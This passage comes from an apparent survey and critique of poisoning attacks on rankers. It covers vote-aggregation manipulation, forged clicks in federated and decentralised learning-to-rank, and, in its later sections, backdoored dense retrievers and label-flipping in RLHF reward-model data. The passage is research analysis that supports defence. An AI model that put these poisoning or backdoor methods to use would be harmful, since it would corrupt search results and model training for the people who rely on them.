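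The paper describes the target as the fixed point of a game in which the attacker turns target scores into votes and the ranker turns those votes back into the target scores. This follows directly from the equations, because the regularised ranker has only one solution. The paper also proves that an equilibrium exists in a general game of this kind. That proof needs a compact set of strategies, and the set of all possible scores isn't compact, but the attack doesn't depend on the theorem.

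In the three-item poll, where A, B and C score 2/3, 0 and −2/3, aiming at exact scores takes more vote changes than needed to put B first. The attacker's target scores are 2/3 for B, 0 for A and −2/3 for C. The closest solution, rounded to whole votes, has five votes for B over A, five for B over C, ten for A over C and one for C over A. Refitting gives exactly the target scores, but the attack takes 21 vote changes, including deleting half of B's wins over C to get the gaps right. Flipping six votes between A and B, which counts as 12 changes, would produce the same order.

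### What the targeted attacker knows and may change

The attacker may add, delete or flip any vote within reach, and the paper sets no limit on the number of changes. It describes this as favouring the attacker in order to expose the ranker's weaknesses. It then tests three levels of knowledge:

- all the votes and the fitted scores;
- all the votes, but only the order of the items, in which case the attacker makes up a score for each position;
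- the fitted scores, but only some of the votes, with the others out of reach.

An attacker who knows only some of the votes first invents a set of hidden votes that, together with the known ones, would produce the ranker's scores. The attacker then replaces the known votes so that the whole collection produces the target scores. The invented votes can be far from the real ones because many sets of hidden votes fit the same scores. With ten items, the scores provide nine independent equations for 90 unknown counts.

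### Attacking Rank Centrality

The paper's other target, Rank Centrality, scores items by how often a random walk visits them. If people have compared items $i$ and $j$, the walk moves from $i$ to $j$ with probability proportional to the share of those comparisons that $j$ won. The attacker designs a new walk that visits the items in the desired proportions, then converts its transition probabilities back into votes.

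Many walks have the same visiting proportions, and the paper gives two ways to build one. The reversible walk satisfies

$$\theta_i P_{ij} = \theta_j P_{ji},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the chance of moving from $i$ to $j$, so moves between two items are equally frequent in both directions. The irreversible walk moves in only one direction between most pairs. The paper chooses both for their low worst-case variance, a measure of how quickly averages over the walk settle, and hopes that this will also limit the influence of votes that the attacker can't see.

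Converting a walk back into votes is harder than designing it. In Rank Centrality, $P_{ij}+P_{ji}$ is the same for every compared pair, because the two items' shares of the votes always add up to one. Most walks don't have this property. The reversible walk can be adjusted to fit, since its condition involves only the ratio of the two chances. Giving $j$ a share $\theta_j/(\theta_i+\theta_j)$ of the votes preserves that ratio and therefore the target scores. The irreversible walk depends on the sizes of its one-way chances, which votes can't reproduce because a one-way pair becomes a unanimous vote, however small the designed chance was.

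### Results of the targeted attack

The experiments targeted four candidates in the election and five photographs in the age data. The table shows how many of these targets the attacks put first.

| Attack | Data | All votes, scores | All votes, order only | Some votes, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HodgeRank | Election | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| HodgeRank | Ages | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
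| Rank Centrality, reversible | Election | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Rank Centrality, reversible | Ages | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rank Centrality, irreversible | Election | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Rank Centrality, irreversible | Ages | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

On the election data, the attack on HodgeRank and the reversible attack on Rank Centrality also produced the whole target order, with a tau of 1 between the target order and the result in every case. On the age data, they mostly put the intended winner first but did not reproduce the rest of the order. Even when the attacker had full knowledge, tau was only 0.16 to 0.34 for HodgeRank and 0.52 to 0.68 for Rank Centrality.

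This conflicts with the theorem that a fully informed attacker gets the exact target scores from HodgeRank. The theorem concerns fractional votes, but rounding to the nearest vote is unlikely to explain the difference. If the 8,017 votes are spread evenly, rounding moves a photograph's score by about 0.004, while neighbouring scores are probably around 0.05 apart. The solver may have stopped before it satisfied the equations. Until the conflict is explained, the age results are evidence that the attacker can choose the winner of such a poll, but not that they can choose the whole order.

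The irreversible attack failed in all 12 election tests and in every age test where the attacker lacked some information. The paper suggests that the attack failed because its construction is complicated, and that spectral ranking with an irreversible matrix may be able to resist targeted attacks. The second suggestion doesn't follow, because the attacker chose the irreversible matrix and the reversible attack beat the same ranker on the same data. The conversion problem is a simpler explanation for at least some of the failures.

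The simulations used ten items and 50 different sets of votes, and the attacker tried to move the second item to first place. The attacks on HodgeRank consistently put it first. In one example, the attack removed 40 votes for the original winner over the target and added votes for the target over five of its opponents. The correlation between the original and attacked vote counts was 0.999, and the paper concludes from this that a minor manipulation is enough. But changing one of 90 counts hardly affects the correlation. An operator who checked the votes between the original winner and the target could still notice that 40 had disappeared.

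### Adding votes while the poll is running

Both earlier attacks assume that the attacker can rewrite a finished collection of votes. *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (Ma et al., 2024) argues that this is often impossible. In its example, an attacker studies a sports ranking on 17 October and finds that the best attack requires changing the results of matches played on 25 September and 2 October, which can no longer be done. Similarly, in an election, a third party usually can't change a ballot after the voter has cast it.

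Their attacker acts while the votes are arriving and can only insert new ones. At each step the attacker knows some or all of the votes so far but nothing about those still to come. The victims are again HodgeRank and Rank Centrality, and the aim is a chosen leader. The attacker works like this:

1. Estimate the current scores from the votes collected so far.
2. Generate the comparison that helps the desired order most, and insert it into the stream.
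3. Repeat as new votes arrive, and stop once the order is no longer ambiguous enough to justify the cost.

The rule for generating votes minimises a risk that combines the expected Kendall distance from the desired order with the relative cost of producing the false comparisons. For an attacker with complete knowledge, Ma and colleagues prove that the rule is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its risk approaches the lowest possible as the process continues. An attacker with incomplete knowledge can't rely on the maximum-likelihood scores and instead uses scores that are robust to the worst distribution in an uncertainty set, which makes the choice of votes more cautious. This set represents what the attacker doesn't know, unlike the uncertainty set in the 2021 paper, which represented what the attacker could do to the votes.

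The operator may keep only a sample of the votes. Ma and colleagues analyse two common sampling methods. Bernoulli sampling keeps each vote with a fixed probability, and reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of fixed size, replacing old votes as new ones arrive. They show that both methods can produce a sample that represents the mixture of honest and false votes, so sampling alone gives no protection. If 100 of 1,100 incoming votes are false and the operator keeps a tenth of all votes, about ten of the 110 votes in the sample will be false.

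The attack is harder when the attacker can't delete or flip votes. If the winner of a pair leads by a share $m$ of the honest votes, the attacker has to supply more than $m/(1+m)$ of all the votes on that pair to reverse the result. For an honest result of 55 to 45, the margin is 0.1 and the attacker needs just over 9% of the total, or 11 votes on top of the 100 honest ones. If the honest votes are unanimous, the attacker needs more than half. An attacker who stops early may also lose the lead. If another 100 honest votes arrive with the same split, the attacker will need ten more to stay ahead, so the number of false votes has to grow with the poll.

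Ma and colleagues report that the method manipulated both rankers in tests on simulated and real data. They also argue that running an offline attack at every step would not be equivalent to their method, because an offline attack may require changing votes that the operator has already collected. As in the 2021 paper, their proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't show who wins, which depends on how many votes the attacker can insert compared with the margin among honest votes.

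### Attack strength at equal numbers of edits

Of the 2021 and 2022 attacks, only the targeted attack was compared in its original paper with others that made the same number of vote changes. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* counts the votes its own attack adds and deletes, then allows three alternatives the same number. The random attack ignores the target. The naive attack adds votes that agree with the target order and deletes votes that disagree with it. The probabilistic attack uses the Bradley–Terry model with the target scores to estimate how likely each comparison is, then adds votes for likely results and deletes votes for unlikely ones. In the simulations, only the paper's own attacks consistently put the target first.

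This comparison is fair in the number of edits, but the alternatives are weak. When the target is the second of ten items, the original and desired orders differ only in how they rank the leader and the target, which is one of the 45 pairs. The naive attack spreads its edits across all 45. One pass through the 90 ordered pairs reduces the gap between the leader's and the target's wins minus losses by four, while 90 edits to the leader-target pair alone would reduce it by 180. In a balanced poll, the naive attack therefore needs about 45 times as many edits as one that only adds votes for the target over the leader, or deletes votes for the leader over the target. The paper leaves this simpler attack out of its comparison, although it does better than the paper's method in the three-item poll.

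The experiments therefore support only the claim that an attacker who takes the ranker's equations into account does better than one who spreads the same number of changes over the whole poll. They don't show how few changes are enough, because the 2021 attacks succeeded at radii that allow most or all of the votes to change, and the 2022 attacks had no limit. Methods that search directly for the most influential votes have succeeded with far fewer changes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues, for example, changed the top model in the Chatbot Arena votes by flipping three votes. A test of attack strength would report how often each method succeeds when it can change a fixed share of the poll, such as 0.1%, 1% or 5%, with the simple attack on the deciding pair as the baseline.

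## Simulations with corrupted clicks

Public datasets for training search rankers contain expert relevance labels but no clicks, so most experiments on corrupted clicks generate the clicks by computer. A typical starting point is MSLR-WEB10K, a Microsoft dataset with 10,000 queries and about 125 documents per query, each labelled from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (perfect). The simulation repeats three steps:

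1. Draw a query at random and let the current ranker pick and order ten of its documents.
2. Let a simulated user read down the list and click each document with a probability that depends on its label.
3. Update the ranker from the clicks.

Some users are malicious and prefer bad documents. After training, the researcher computes NDCG on separate test queries using the expert labels, which the attacker can't change.

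### Random mistakes and deliberate ones

Early simulations suggested that learning from clicks is robust to noise. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) simulated 4,000 users searching an artificial collection through Osmot, a search engine that infers preferences from clicks and reworded queries. The users judged documents from short abstracts and often misjudged them. At the four noise levels tested, 5%, 11%, 18% and 48% of the inferred preferences were wrong. The ranker improved at every level, though less with more noise. Radlinski and Joachims estimated from disagreements between human judges that the error rate in real data is between 7% and 14%.

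At the highest noise level, the users ignored the abstracts altogether. The ranker still learned because users read from the top and stopped when they had opened a fully relevant document, so their last click was often on such a document.

Random errors weaken the signal without changing its direction, so more data can make up for them. If each preference is wrong with probability $e$, the correct preferences outnumber the wrong ones by $1-2e$ of the total, and the amount of data needed grows like $1/(1-2e)^2$. This is 1.2 times the error-free amount at 5% errors and 625 times at 48%.

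An attacker's errors all point the same way. Suppose a share $f$ of the preferences comes from attackers who always reverse the truth. They outweigh the honest users when

$$f > \frac{1-2e}{1+(1-2e)}.$$

When 11% of honest preferences are wrong, an attacker needs to supply 44% of all preferences to reverse what the ranker learns. When 48% are wrong, the attacker needs only 4%, so a ranker that can learn from very noisy users is also easy to mislead. Attackers can also focus on a single target. Osmot has a separate weight for each pair of a word and a document, so someone promoting one page for one word mainly has to outnumber the honest users who searched for that word.

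In *Are Click-through Data Adequate for Learning Web Search Rankings?*, Dou, Song and colleagues (2008) added forged clicks to 46 days of logs from a commercial search engine. They trained their ranker to place documents with more clicks above those with fewer. For some of the 10,000 training queries, they randomly picked documents without clicks and raised each one's click count to 100 million. With one such document in each of 5,000 queries, NDCG over the top five results fell by only 0.005, and the ranker still did better than one trained on human labels.

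The attack falsifies only roughly 5% of the training data, which is the lowest noise level in Radlinski and Joachims's test. Giving a document 100 million clicks creates the same preferences as giving it one more click than the most-clicked document. Each query had about 58 documents and 490 preferences, so putting a false document on top adds at most about 57 false preferences. Dou and colleagues chose the documents at random, so the false preferences had no common feature for the ranker to learn. Average NDCG doesn't show whether the spammed documents themselves rose in the ranking.

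### Attacks on rankers trained by gradient steps

Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent (DBGD) is an early method for training a ranker while it serves users. For each query, it creates a new version of the ranker by shifting the weights slightly in a random direction, then mixes the results of the old and new versions in one list. If users click more of the new version's results, the weights move a small step in that direction. The only information used from each search is which version won, so an attacker who can change the clicks can pick the winner and accept only the steps that lead towards the weights they want.

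*Poisoning Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Bamrara, 2021), a master's thesis from the University of Virginia, studies attackers who change users' feedback to steer DBGD towards their own goal. It proposes two strategies, the naive intersection attack and the frequency attack, and finds that DBGD is not robust to them. Two years later, Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues described their work on list-altering and attack-then-quit strategies as the first study of adversarial attacks on online learning to rank. Their claim to be first can hold only for attacks on rankers with stochastic click models.

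Later simulations mostly use Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent, or PDGD. It draws each list at random, giving documents with higher scores a better chance of a high place, and infers that a clicked document is better than an unclicked one that the user examined. It then moves the weights to make that preference more likely. To correct for position bias, it compares the list $R$ that the user saw with the list $R^*$ in which the two documents trade places, and weights the preference by

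$$\rho = \frac{P(R^*)}{P(R)+P(R^*)}.$$

With two documents whose scores differ by 1, the ranker puts the higher-scoring one first 73% of the time. A preference inferred from that order gets a weight of 0.27, and one inferred from the reverse order gets 0.73, so both orders have the same total influence on average. The weight doesn't depend on which document the user clicked, so a forged preference counts as much as an honest one from the same list and moves the ranker's parameters in the opposite direction.

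### Reversed clicks in a federated ranker

A federated ranker keeps clicks on users' own machines. Each client trains a copy of the ranker on its own clicks and sends the resulting weights to a server, which averages them and returns the new ranker. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (Wang and Zuccon, 2023) tested such a system with ten clients, one to four of them malicious. Every client ran five queries in each of 10,000 rounds. The setting is similar to a few hospitals that share a ranker but are not allowed to share patient records.

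The honest users followed one of three standard click patterns, and the malicious users reversed the first pattern. The table shows the chance of a click for each label.

| User | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Difference between 4 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Navigational | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Informational | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
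| Malicious | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |

The last column gives the chance that a user's clicks produce a correct preference between a perfect and an irrelevant document, minus the chance that they produce a wrong one. If the user clicks the two documents with probabilities $a$ and $b$, this difference is $a(1-b)-b(1-a) = a-b$. With simple averaging, malicious clients therefore reverse such a pair once they make up 50% of clients if the honest users are perfect, 47% if they are navigational and 33% if they are informational. The true figure for navigational users is probably lower, because they often stop after a click and so supply fewer preferences per search.

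NDCG fell further with each added attacker, and informational users were the easiest to outweigh. Two malicious clients in ten significantly damaged the ranker when honest users were navigational or informational. With perfect users, the losses became considerable only when many clients were malicious. Wang and Zuccon plot these losses over the course of training instead of listing them. They found the same pattern on four datasets, with both a linear ranker and a neural ranker with one hidden layer of 64 units.

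### Altering the model directly

A malicious client can send the server any weights, so it doesn't have to forge clicks. Wang and Zuccon tested two attacks of this kind. In "Little Is Enough", the attackers compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each weight across their own honestly trained models, then all send $\mu - z\sigma$, where $z$ is small enough that the shift looks like normal variation. This attack, the noise attack mentioned earlier, was weaker than falsified clicks except with four attackers among perfect users on the Yahoo dataset.

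The second, Fang's attack, targets the rule the server uses to combine models. The attackers estimate which way honest training is moving each weight, then push it the other way as far as the rule allows. This was the strongest attack in most settings when the attackers knew all the honest clients' models. Attackers who knew only their own models did worse when they made up one or two of every ten clients, but about as well when they made up three or four, because they then had enough honestly trained models of their own to make the estimate.

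The server can replace the average with a rule designed to ignore outliers. Wang and Zuccon tested four:

- Krum keeps only one client's model, the one closest to its neighbours.
- Multi-Krum averages the $n-m$ models that Krum rates best, where $n$ is the number of clients and $m$ the number of attackers.
- The trimmed mean drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest values of each weight and averages the rest.
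- The median takes the middle value of each weight.

The first three rules need $m$, which the experiments set to the true number of attackers. With four attackers in ten, the trimmed mean drops eight of the ten values and averages the middle two, so it is the same as the median.

Colluding clients can make Krum select their model. With $n$ clients, $m$ of them attackers, Krum adds up each model's distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours and selects the model with the smallest total. Suppose there are ten clients, the honest models are all a distance $d$ apart, and the attackers send identical copies of a model at distance $D$ from every honest one. Krum selects a single attacker's model only if $D < d$. Two attackers are each other's neighbours at distance zero, which raises the limit on $D$ to $1.2d$. The limit is $1.7d$ for three attackers and $4d$ for four, though Krum's guarantee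 requires $n > 2m+2$ and so no longer applies with four. Noisy honest users also increase $d$, which allows the attackers' model to be farther from the honest ones.

Krum generally helped against reversed clicks when at least two clients were malicious, but it failed on the small MQ2007 dataset and on MSLR-WEB10K with informational users and four attackers. Multi-Krum did slightly better than Krum with navigational users and worse with informational ones. The trimmed mean and median gave less protection on most datasets and did poorly with informational users when three or four clients were malicious. None of the rules helped much against a single attacker.

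The best defence depends on the attack, so an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't rely on one test to choose a defence. Krum worked best against reversed clicks, but Fang's attack was more successful against Krum and Multi-Krum than against the trimmed mean and median.

Without an attack, Krum and the median produced worse rankers than plain averaging, and Wang and Zuccon warn in their key findings that the trimmed mean does too. Krum does worse because it learns from only one client's five searches in each round and discards the other 45. Wang and Zuccon suggest turning such defences on only after detecting an attack, but that requires a reliable detector.

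### Removing a malicious client afterwards

If the operator identifies a malicious client, retraining from scratch would remove its influence, but every honest client would have to repeat its work. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* tests a method that requires less computation. During the original training, clients save every tenth update. To remove a client, the others retrain for a tenth as many rounds, with fewer new searches in each. They take the direction of each update from the new searches and its length from the saved update. With three searches per round instead of five, this takes about one-seventeenth as many local training steps as retraining from scratch.

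In the experiment, the removed client sent its model multiplied by −2 to make its influence visible. One such client in ten was enough to damage the ranker. If the other nine send similar models, the average is $(9-2)/10 = 0.7$ times as large as an honest model. The ranker therefore loses 30% of what it has learned in every round, so its weights depend mostly on the last few rounds of clicks.

The retraining method that needed less computation produced a better ranker than the poisoned one. But when all ten clients were honest, removing one had no noticeable effect on NDCG. So the operator can't find a careful attacker just by removing clients one at a time and looking for an improvement.

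### Rankers without a server

*Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, from June 2026, studies networks in which users' machines exchange models directly. In its main experiment, 100 nodes, 20 of them malicious, took turns searching. Each node searched 300 times and sent its updated model to seven random others after each search.

The paper's defence, RankGuard, has each node test a received model on its own past clicks. For each past search $q$, the node calculates how well a model predicts the user's preferences, using PDGD's weights to correct for position:

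$$S(q,\theta) = \sum_{i \text{ preferred to } j} \rho_{ij} \log P_\theta(i \succ j).$$

It then takes the difference between the received model's score and its own model's score for each search. If these differences have mean $\bar X$ and standard deviation $s$ over $Q$ searches, the node computes

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{Q}\,\bar X}{s}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma(4t),$$

and replaces its model with a mixture of $\alpha$ parts of the received model and $1-\alpha$ parts of its own. With 100 past searches and an average improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation, $t=1$ and $\alpha = 0.98$. The node then gives up nearly all of its own model on fairly weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a $t$ this high about one time in six.

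The next table shows NDCG over the top ten results when the malicious nodes reversed their clicks. In the "attackers excluded" column, nodes were given the attackers' identities and ignored their models. In the "alone" column, nodes never exchanged models. The older defences are three statistical filters, which were given the true share of attackers, and two methods that compare a received model with the result of training on the node's own clicks.

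| Dataset | Honest users | Attackers excluded | Alone | No defence | Best older defence | RankGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEB30K | Perfect | 0.415 | 0.326 | 0.089 | 0.403 | 0.404 |
| WEB30K | Informational | 0.335 | 0.278 | 0.107 | 0.317 | 0.324 |
| MQ2007 | Perfect | 0.464 | 0.434 | 0.147 | 0.460 | 0.472 |
| MQ2007 | Informational | 0.441 | 0.364 | 0.158 | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Yahoo | Perfect | 0.712 | 0.678 | 0.443 | 0.703 | 0.691 |
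| Yahoo | Informational | 0.699 | 0.615 | 0.448 | 0.677 | 0.622 |
| Istella | Perfect | 0.565 | 0.500 | 0.004 | 0.556 | 0.557 |
| Istella | Informational | 0.531 | 0.287 | 0.007 | 0.429 | 0.303 |

Without a defence, nodes did far worse than if they had never joined the network. On Istella, hardly any relevant documents remained in the top ten. Reversed clicks also damaged undefended nodes more than the two attacks that altered models directly, in all 12 combinations of dataset and user type, even though reversing clicks required no knowledge of other nodes.

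These losses are larger than the federated results would suggest. By the earlier calculation, corrupting a fifth of clients should weaken the signal from perfect users but not reverse it. The difference is probably because a federated client starts every round from the server's model, so it can add only five searches' worth of damage at a time. In a system without a server, a malicious node can keep training its own reversed model and ignore the models it receives. Scaling up all of a linear ranker's weights doesn't change its rankings, but it does give the model more influence on an average, so one reversed model with large weights can cancel several honest ones.

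RankGuard came first or tied for first in seven of the 12 combinations under reversed clicks. It did worst with informational users, whose noisy click history is a poor test of other users' models, and on Istella it barely improved on training alone. The statistical filters did better there because they compare many models with each other instead of relying on one user's clicks.

The ranking of the defences changed when attackers altered their models directly. Under the Little Is Enough attack, on WEB30K with perfect users, RankGuard scored 0.391, nodes with no defence scored 0.245, and the filter that discards the most distant models scored 0.128. Under an attack that pushed the victim's own model backwards, RankGuard did best in all 12 combinations. It took 0.13 seconds to check a linear model against 1,000 past searches, while the two older methods that use a node's own clicks took about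 eight seconds.

### An attack designed to pass RankGuard

A fair test of a defence includes an attacker who knows how it works. The paper's adaptive attacker knows the victim's current model $\theta_u$ and all the victim's past searches. It first trains a model to fit those searches very closely, so that RankGuard will accept it. It then adjusts that model $\theta_v$ to minimise

$$-\cos(\theta_v-\theta_u,\ \hat g) + \big(1-\alpha(\theta_v)\big)^2,$$

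where $\hat g$ is the direction that most reduces the victim's fit to its own past clicks. The first term makes the change harmful and the second keeps it acceptable.

After 17,500 searches across the network, the attack had left nodes using RankGuard with an NDCG of 0.28, lower than they would have reached alone. The defence also rejected honest models throughout, because the attacker's models fitted the victim's history better than honest ones could.

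The proposed remedy is to test each model on a random fifth of the past searches, so that the attacker can't calculate $\alpha$ exactly. This raised NDCG above 0.4, close to the result with attackers excluded. The defence needed 80 to 150 searches per node to overcome the attack, so new users remained exposed. Part of the improvement may come from a less strict test. With a fifth of the data, a typical $t$ of −1 shrinks to about −0.45, which raises $\alpha$ from 0.02 to 0.14 and lets in more honest models that the full test would reject. An attacker could respond by maximising the average $\alpha$ over many random subsets.

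It is a strong assumption that an attacker knows a victim's whole search history, but a targeted attacker might need to know less. RankGuard checks only the searches that the user has already made, so a model that ranks those well and promotes one seller's product for other queries could pass. This would be easier with a neural ranker than a linear one, because a linear ranker applies the same small set of weights to every query. The experiments measured only attacks meant to make the whole ranking worse.

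### The limits of simulated clicks

Radlinski and Joachims chose simulation because real users are slow to study and leave when the results are bad, and because a simulation lets researchers control the noise. Their model's clicks followed a similar pattern to those of 36 students in an eye-tracking study. The federated and decentralised studies give their malicious users the perfect user's click probabilities in reverse order, with no basis in observations of real malicious clicking, such as that of a click farm.

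A simulated attacker has access to the expert label of every document and can always pick the worst one, while a real attacker would have to guess. But the simulated attacker searches only as often as an honest user and draws its queries at random, whereas a real attacker could use a script to search thousands of times for the one query that matters to them. A 20% share of malicious clients in a simulation therefore can't be converted into the number of clicks or the price of a real attack.

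The simulated clicks and the test also come from the same expert labels, so the preferences the ranker learns from honest users nearly always match those used to score it. Real clicks match expert labels less closely. In Dou and colleagues' logs, the correlation between click counts and expert labels, measured by a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, was only 0.20 among clicked training documents and 0.35 with unclicked ones included. A real attack might lower users' satisfaction more than it lowers NDCG on expert labels, or less.

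Details of the simulation can decide the result. In the decentralised study with informational users, RankGuard did better when half the nodes used the Little Is Enough attack than when none did. The paper's explanation is that nodes searched in strict rotation, so the honest models were nearly equal and the attack added only a little noise around their mean, which may have helped training. Real users don't take turns, so the same attack could behave quite differently on a network where some people search a hundred times a day and others once a week.

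## Experiments on text retrievers and reward models

The rankers in the click simulations score each document using a list of hand-chosen numerical features, such as word counts. Dense retrievers and reward models score the text itself, but they are also trained on comparisons.

A dense retriever finds passages that answer a query, often for a language model that will use them in its reply. One neural network turns the query $q$ into a vector, another does the same for each passage $p$, and the inner product of the two vectors is the score $s(q,p)$. Each training example contains a query, a passage $p^+$ that answers it, and several negative examples $p_1,\dots,p_K$, which are passages that should score lower. Apart from a scaling constant, the loss is

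$$-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)}+\sum_k e^{s(q,p_k)}},$$

the softmax loss with one relevant item. With a single negative it becomes $\log(1+e^{s(q,p_1)-s(q,p^+)})$, the pairwise logistic loss. A reward model minimises the same expression, with a prompt in place of the query and two responses in place of the passages.

Poisoning a text retriever or reward model therefore works much like poisoning a poll, except that the model takes text as input instead of item identities. Because the network uses the same weights to score every text, a false comparison can also change the scores of texts that were not in the data.

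### Grammatical errors as a trigger

In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) built a retriever that tends to return the attacker's passages when a query contains a grammatical error and otherwise works normally. The attack changes both the training data and the index.

The researchers altered 20% of the training examples by adding grammatical errors to both the query and the passage that answers it. The errors imitate 27 types found in student essays, such as wrong articles and verb forms. Each altered passage still answers its query, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. The researchers also planted 10,000 passages with the same kinds of error in the index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, or 0.048% of the total. The retriever learns from the training data to match ungrammatical queries with ungrammatical passages, so it ranks the planted passages higher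 for such queries, whatever the passages are about.

The table shows how often at least one planted passage appeared in the results.

| Question set | Top 5, no errors in query | Top 5, errors | Top 50, no errors | Top 50, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5% | 18.9% | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| WebQuestions | 0.3% | 12.5% | 3.7% | 35.3% |
| CuratedTREC | 0.4% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 31.1% |
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 41.9% | 4.7% | 73.5% |
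| SQuAD | 1.5% | 52.2% | 6.1% | 74.0% |

The rates for error-free queries are not far above chance, since fifty passages drawn at random would include a planted one 2.4% of the time. The share of these queries with a correct passage in the top five also changed by little more than a percentage point.

The often-quoted 0.048% is only the poisoned share of the index. The attack also requires altering a fifth of the training data, a much larger share, which few outsiders could do. It counts as successful if any one of 10,000 planted passages appears in the results, which is of little use to someone promoting a single page. When Long and colleagues planted 100 ungrammatical film reviews instead, 14.5% of ungrammatical WebQuestions queries returned one in the top 25. Their main results don't include a clean retriever given ungrammatical queries, so some of these matches may have occurred without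 the attack.

### Why the negative examples matter

Retriever designers get negative examples from two main sources. In-batch negatives are the correct passages of other queries in the same training batch, so they need no extra collection. Hard negatives, found with an older keyword method called BM25, share many words with the query but don't answer it. Long and colleagues compared several mixtures on WebQuestions. The percentages are again the share of queries with a planted passage in the top 50.

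| Negatives for each query | Queries with errors | Queries without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 14.7% | 1.7% |
| 127 in-batch, altered passages removed | 25.7% | 7.0% |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | 32.9% | 3.9% |
| 63 in-batch with altered passages removed, 64 hard | 72.7% | 22.0% |
| 128 hard | 82.7% | 40.9% |

The in-batch negatives protect the retriever because some of them are ungrammatical too. If 20% of examples are altered, about 25 of the 127 in-batch negatives contain errors. Suppose the retriever can't yet score passages by topic and only adds a bonus when both query and passage are ungrammatical. For an altered query, the loss starts at $\ln 128 \approx 4.9$. The bonus alone can't bring it below $\ln 26 \approx 3.3$, because 25 negatives receive the same bonus as the correct passage. With only hard negatives, which come almost entirely from unaltered text, the correct passage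 is the only ungrammatical candidate, so the bonus can bring the loss to zero.

The fourth row is the best evidence for this explanation. It differs from the third only in that the altered passages no longer serve as negatives, and its success rate is more than twice as high. But removing altered passages from the negatives has a much smaller effect when all the negatives are in-batch, so hard negatives must also help the attacker in another way. They are probably harder to reject by topic, which makes grammar a more useful clue.

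When training uses only hard negatives, ungrammatical passages appear almost exclusively as correct answers. The retriever can then learn to favour them for every query, which would explain why planted passages appear for 41% of error-free queries. An operator would be much more likely to notice that.

A designer could use the same mechanism as a defence by adding suspicious passages to the negatives. *RAGuard* (2026) defends against index poisoning in a similar way, using poisoned rewrites of the correct document as negatives. It found no meaningful gain on a collection outside the training domain, but the attack rarely worked there even without the defence.

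Long and colleagues also tried to filter the index with GPT-2, a small language model that estimates how likely a text is. This easily caught passages written by an earlier gradient-based attack, but the passages with grammatical errors looked much like ordinary Wikipedia text. Paraphrasing each query removed many of the errors, but it added a step and sometimes changed the meaning. They did not test automatic grammar correction because, they reasoned, a victim wouldn't know the trigger. But an operator might correct queries for other reasons, which would weaken the attack by accident.

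### When the attacker trains the retriever

Training a retriever is expensive, so many people download one. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) study an attacker who publishes a poisoned retriever but does not alter the index. The victim uses the retriever for agentic search, in which a language model reads the results, writes a new query and searches again until it is ready to answer.

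The researchers trained two retrievers on 27,500 normal examples and 2,750 poisoned ones, 9.1% of the total. In the poisoned examples, the question contained the word "author" and the passage marked as correct was an existing article about Pavia Cathedral. Between 99.8% and 100% of questions with the trigger word then brought that article into the top three results in every round of searching, compared with about 2% of questions without an added trigger. The final answers' overlap with the correct ones, scored from 0 to 100, fell by 22 to 30 points.

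The cathedral kept its place while the language model changed its queries. This is impressive, but the system helps by attaching the original question to every new query, so the trigger word reaches the retriever each time.

The attacker here controls the whole training process, which is more power than a data poisoning attacker normally has. The poisoned examples are ordinary question-and-passage pairs, so contributing them to somebody else's training set might also work, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. A victim who had the data could notice that one cathedral was the answer to 2,750 questions, but a victim who downloads only the finished model can't make that check.

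Xu and colleagues also tested another version of the backdoor, which makes the retriever return irrelevant passages, and could not remove it by fine-tuning the retriever on 27,500 clean examples. The answer score on triggered questions from HotpotQA went from 25.6 to 25.5, compared with about 55 on clean questions. Deleting the smallest 30% of the weights before fine-tuning did no better. Several detectors could distinguish triggered from clean inputs, but Xu and colleagues show that an attacker can weaken the signal these detectors use and keep the backdoor.

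### Flipping labels in preference data

An attacker who targets a reward model can flip the label on an existing comparison or inject a new pair, but flipping labels only makes use of text already in the data. Suppose a reward model is linear in its features, and one feature records whether a response mentions Coca-Cola. If no response in the data mentions it, flipping labels cannot change that feature's weight, but injecting a single pair can.

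If the preferred response leads by $a$ in score, flipping the label raises the pair's loss by exactly $a$, from $\log(1+e^{-a})$ to $\log(1+e^{a})$. *RLHFPoison* (2023) used this gap to choose flips that would make a language model write longer answers. The method first finds pairs whose flipped label would reward the longer response. It then drops those with a large gap, because flipping them would noticeably raise the loss, and flips the remaining pairs with the greatest difference in length. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the attacker is an insider, the platform that trains the model, and it flips labels only on pairs about a chosen topic.

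In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried two approaches to making one chosen response outscore as many others as possible. They asked how many preference labels an attacker would have to flip to do this.

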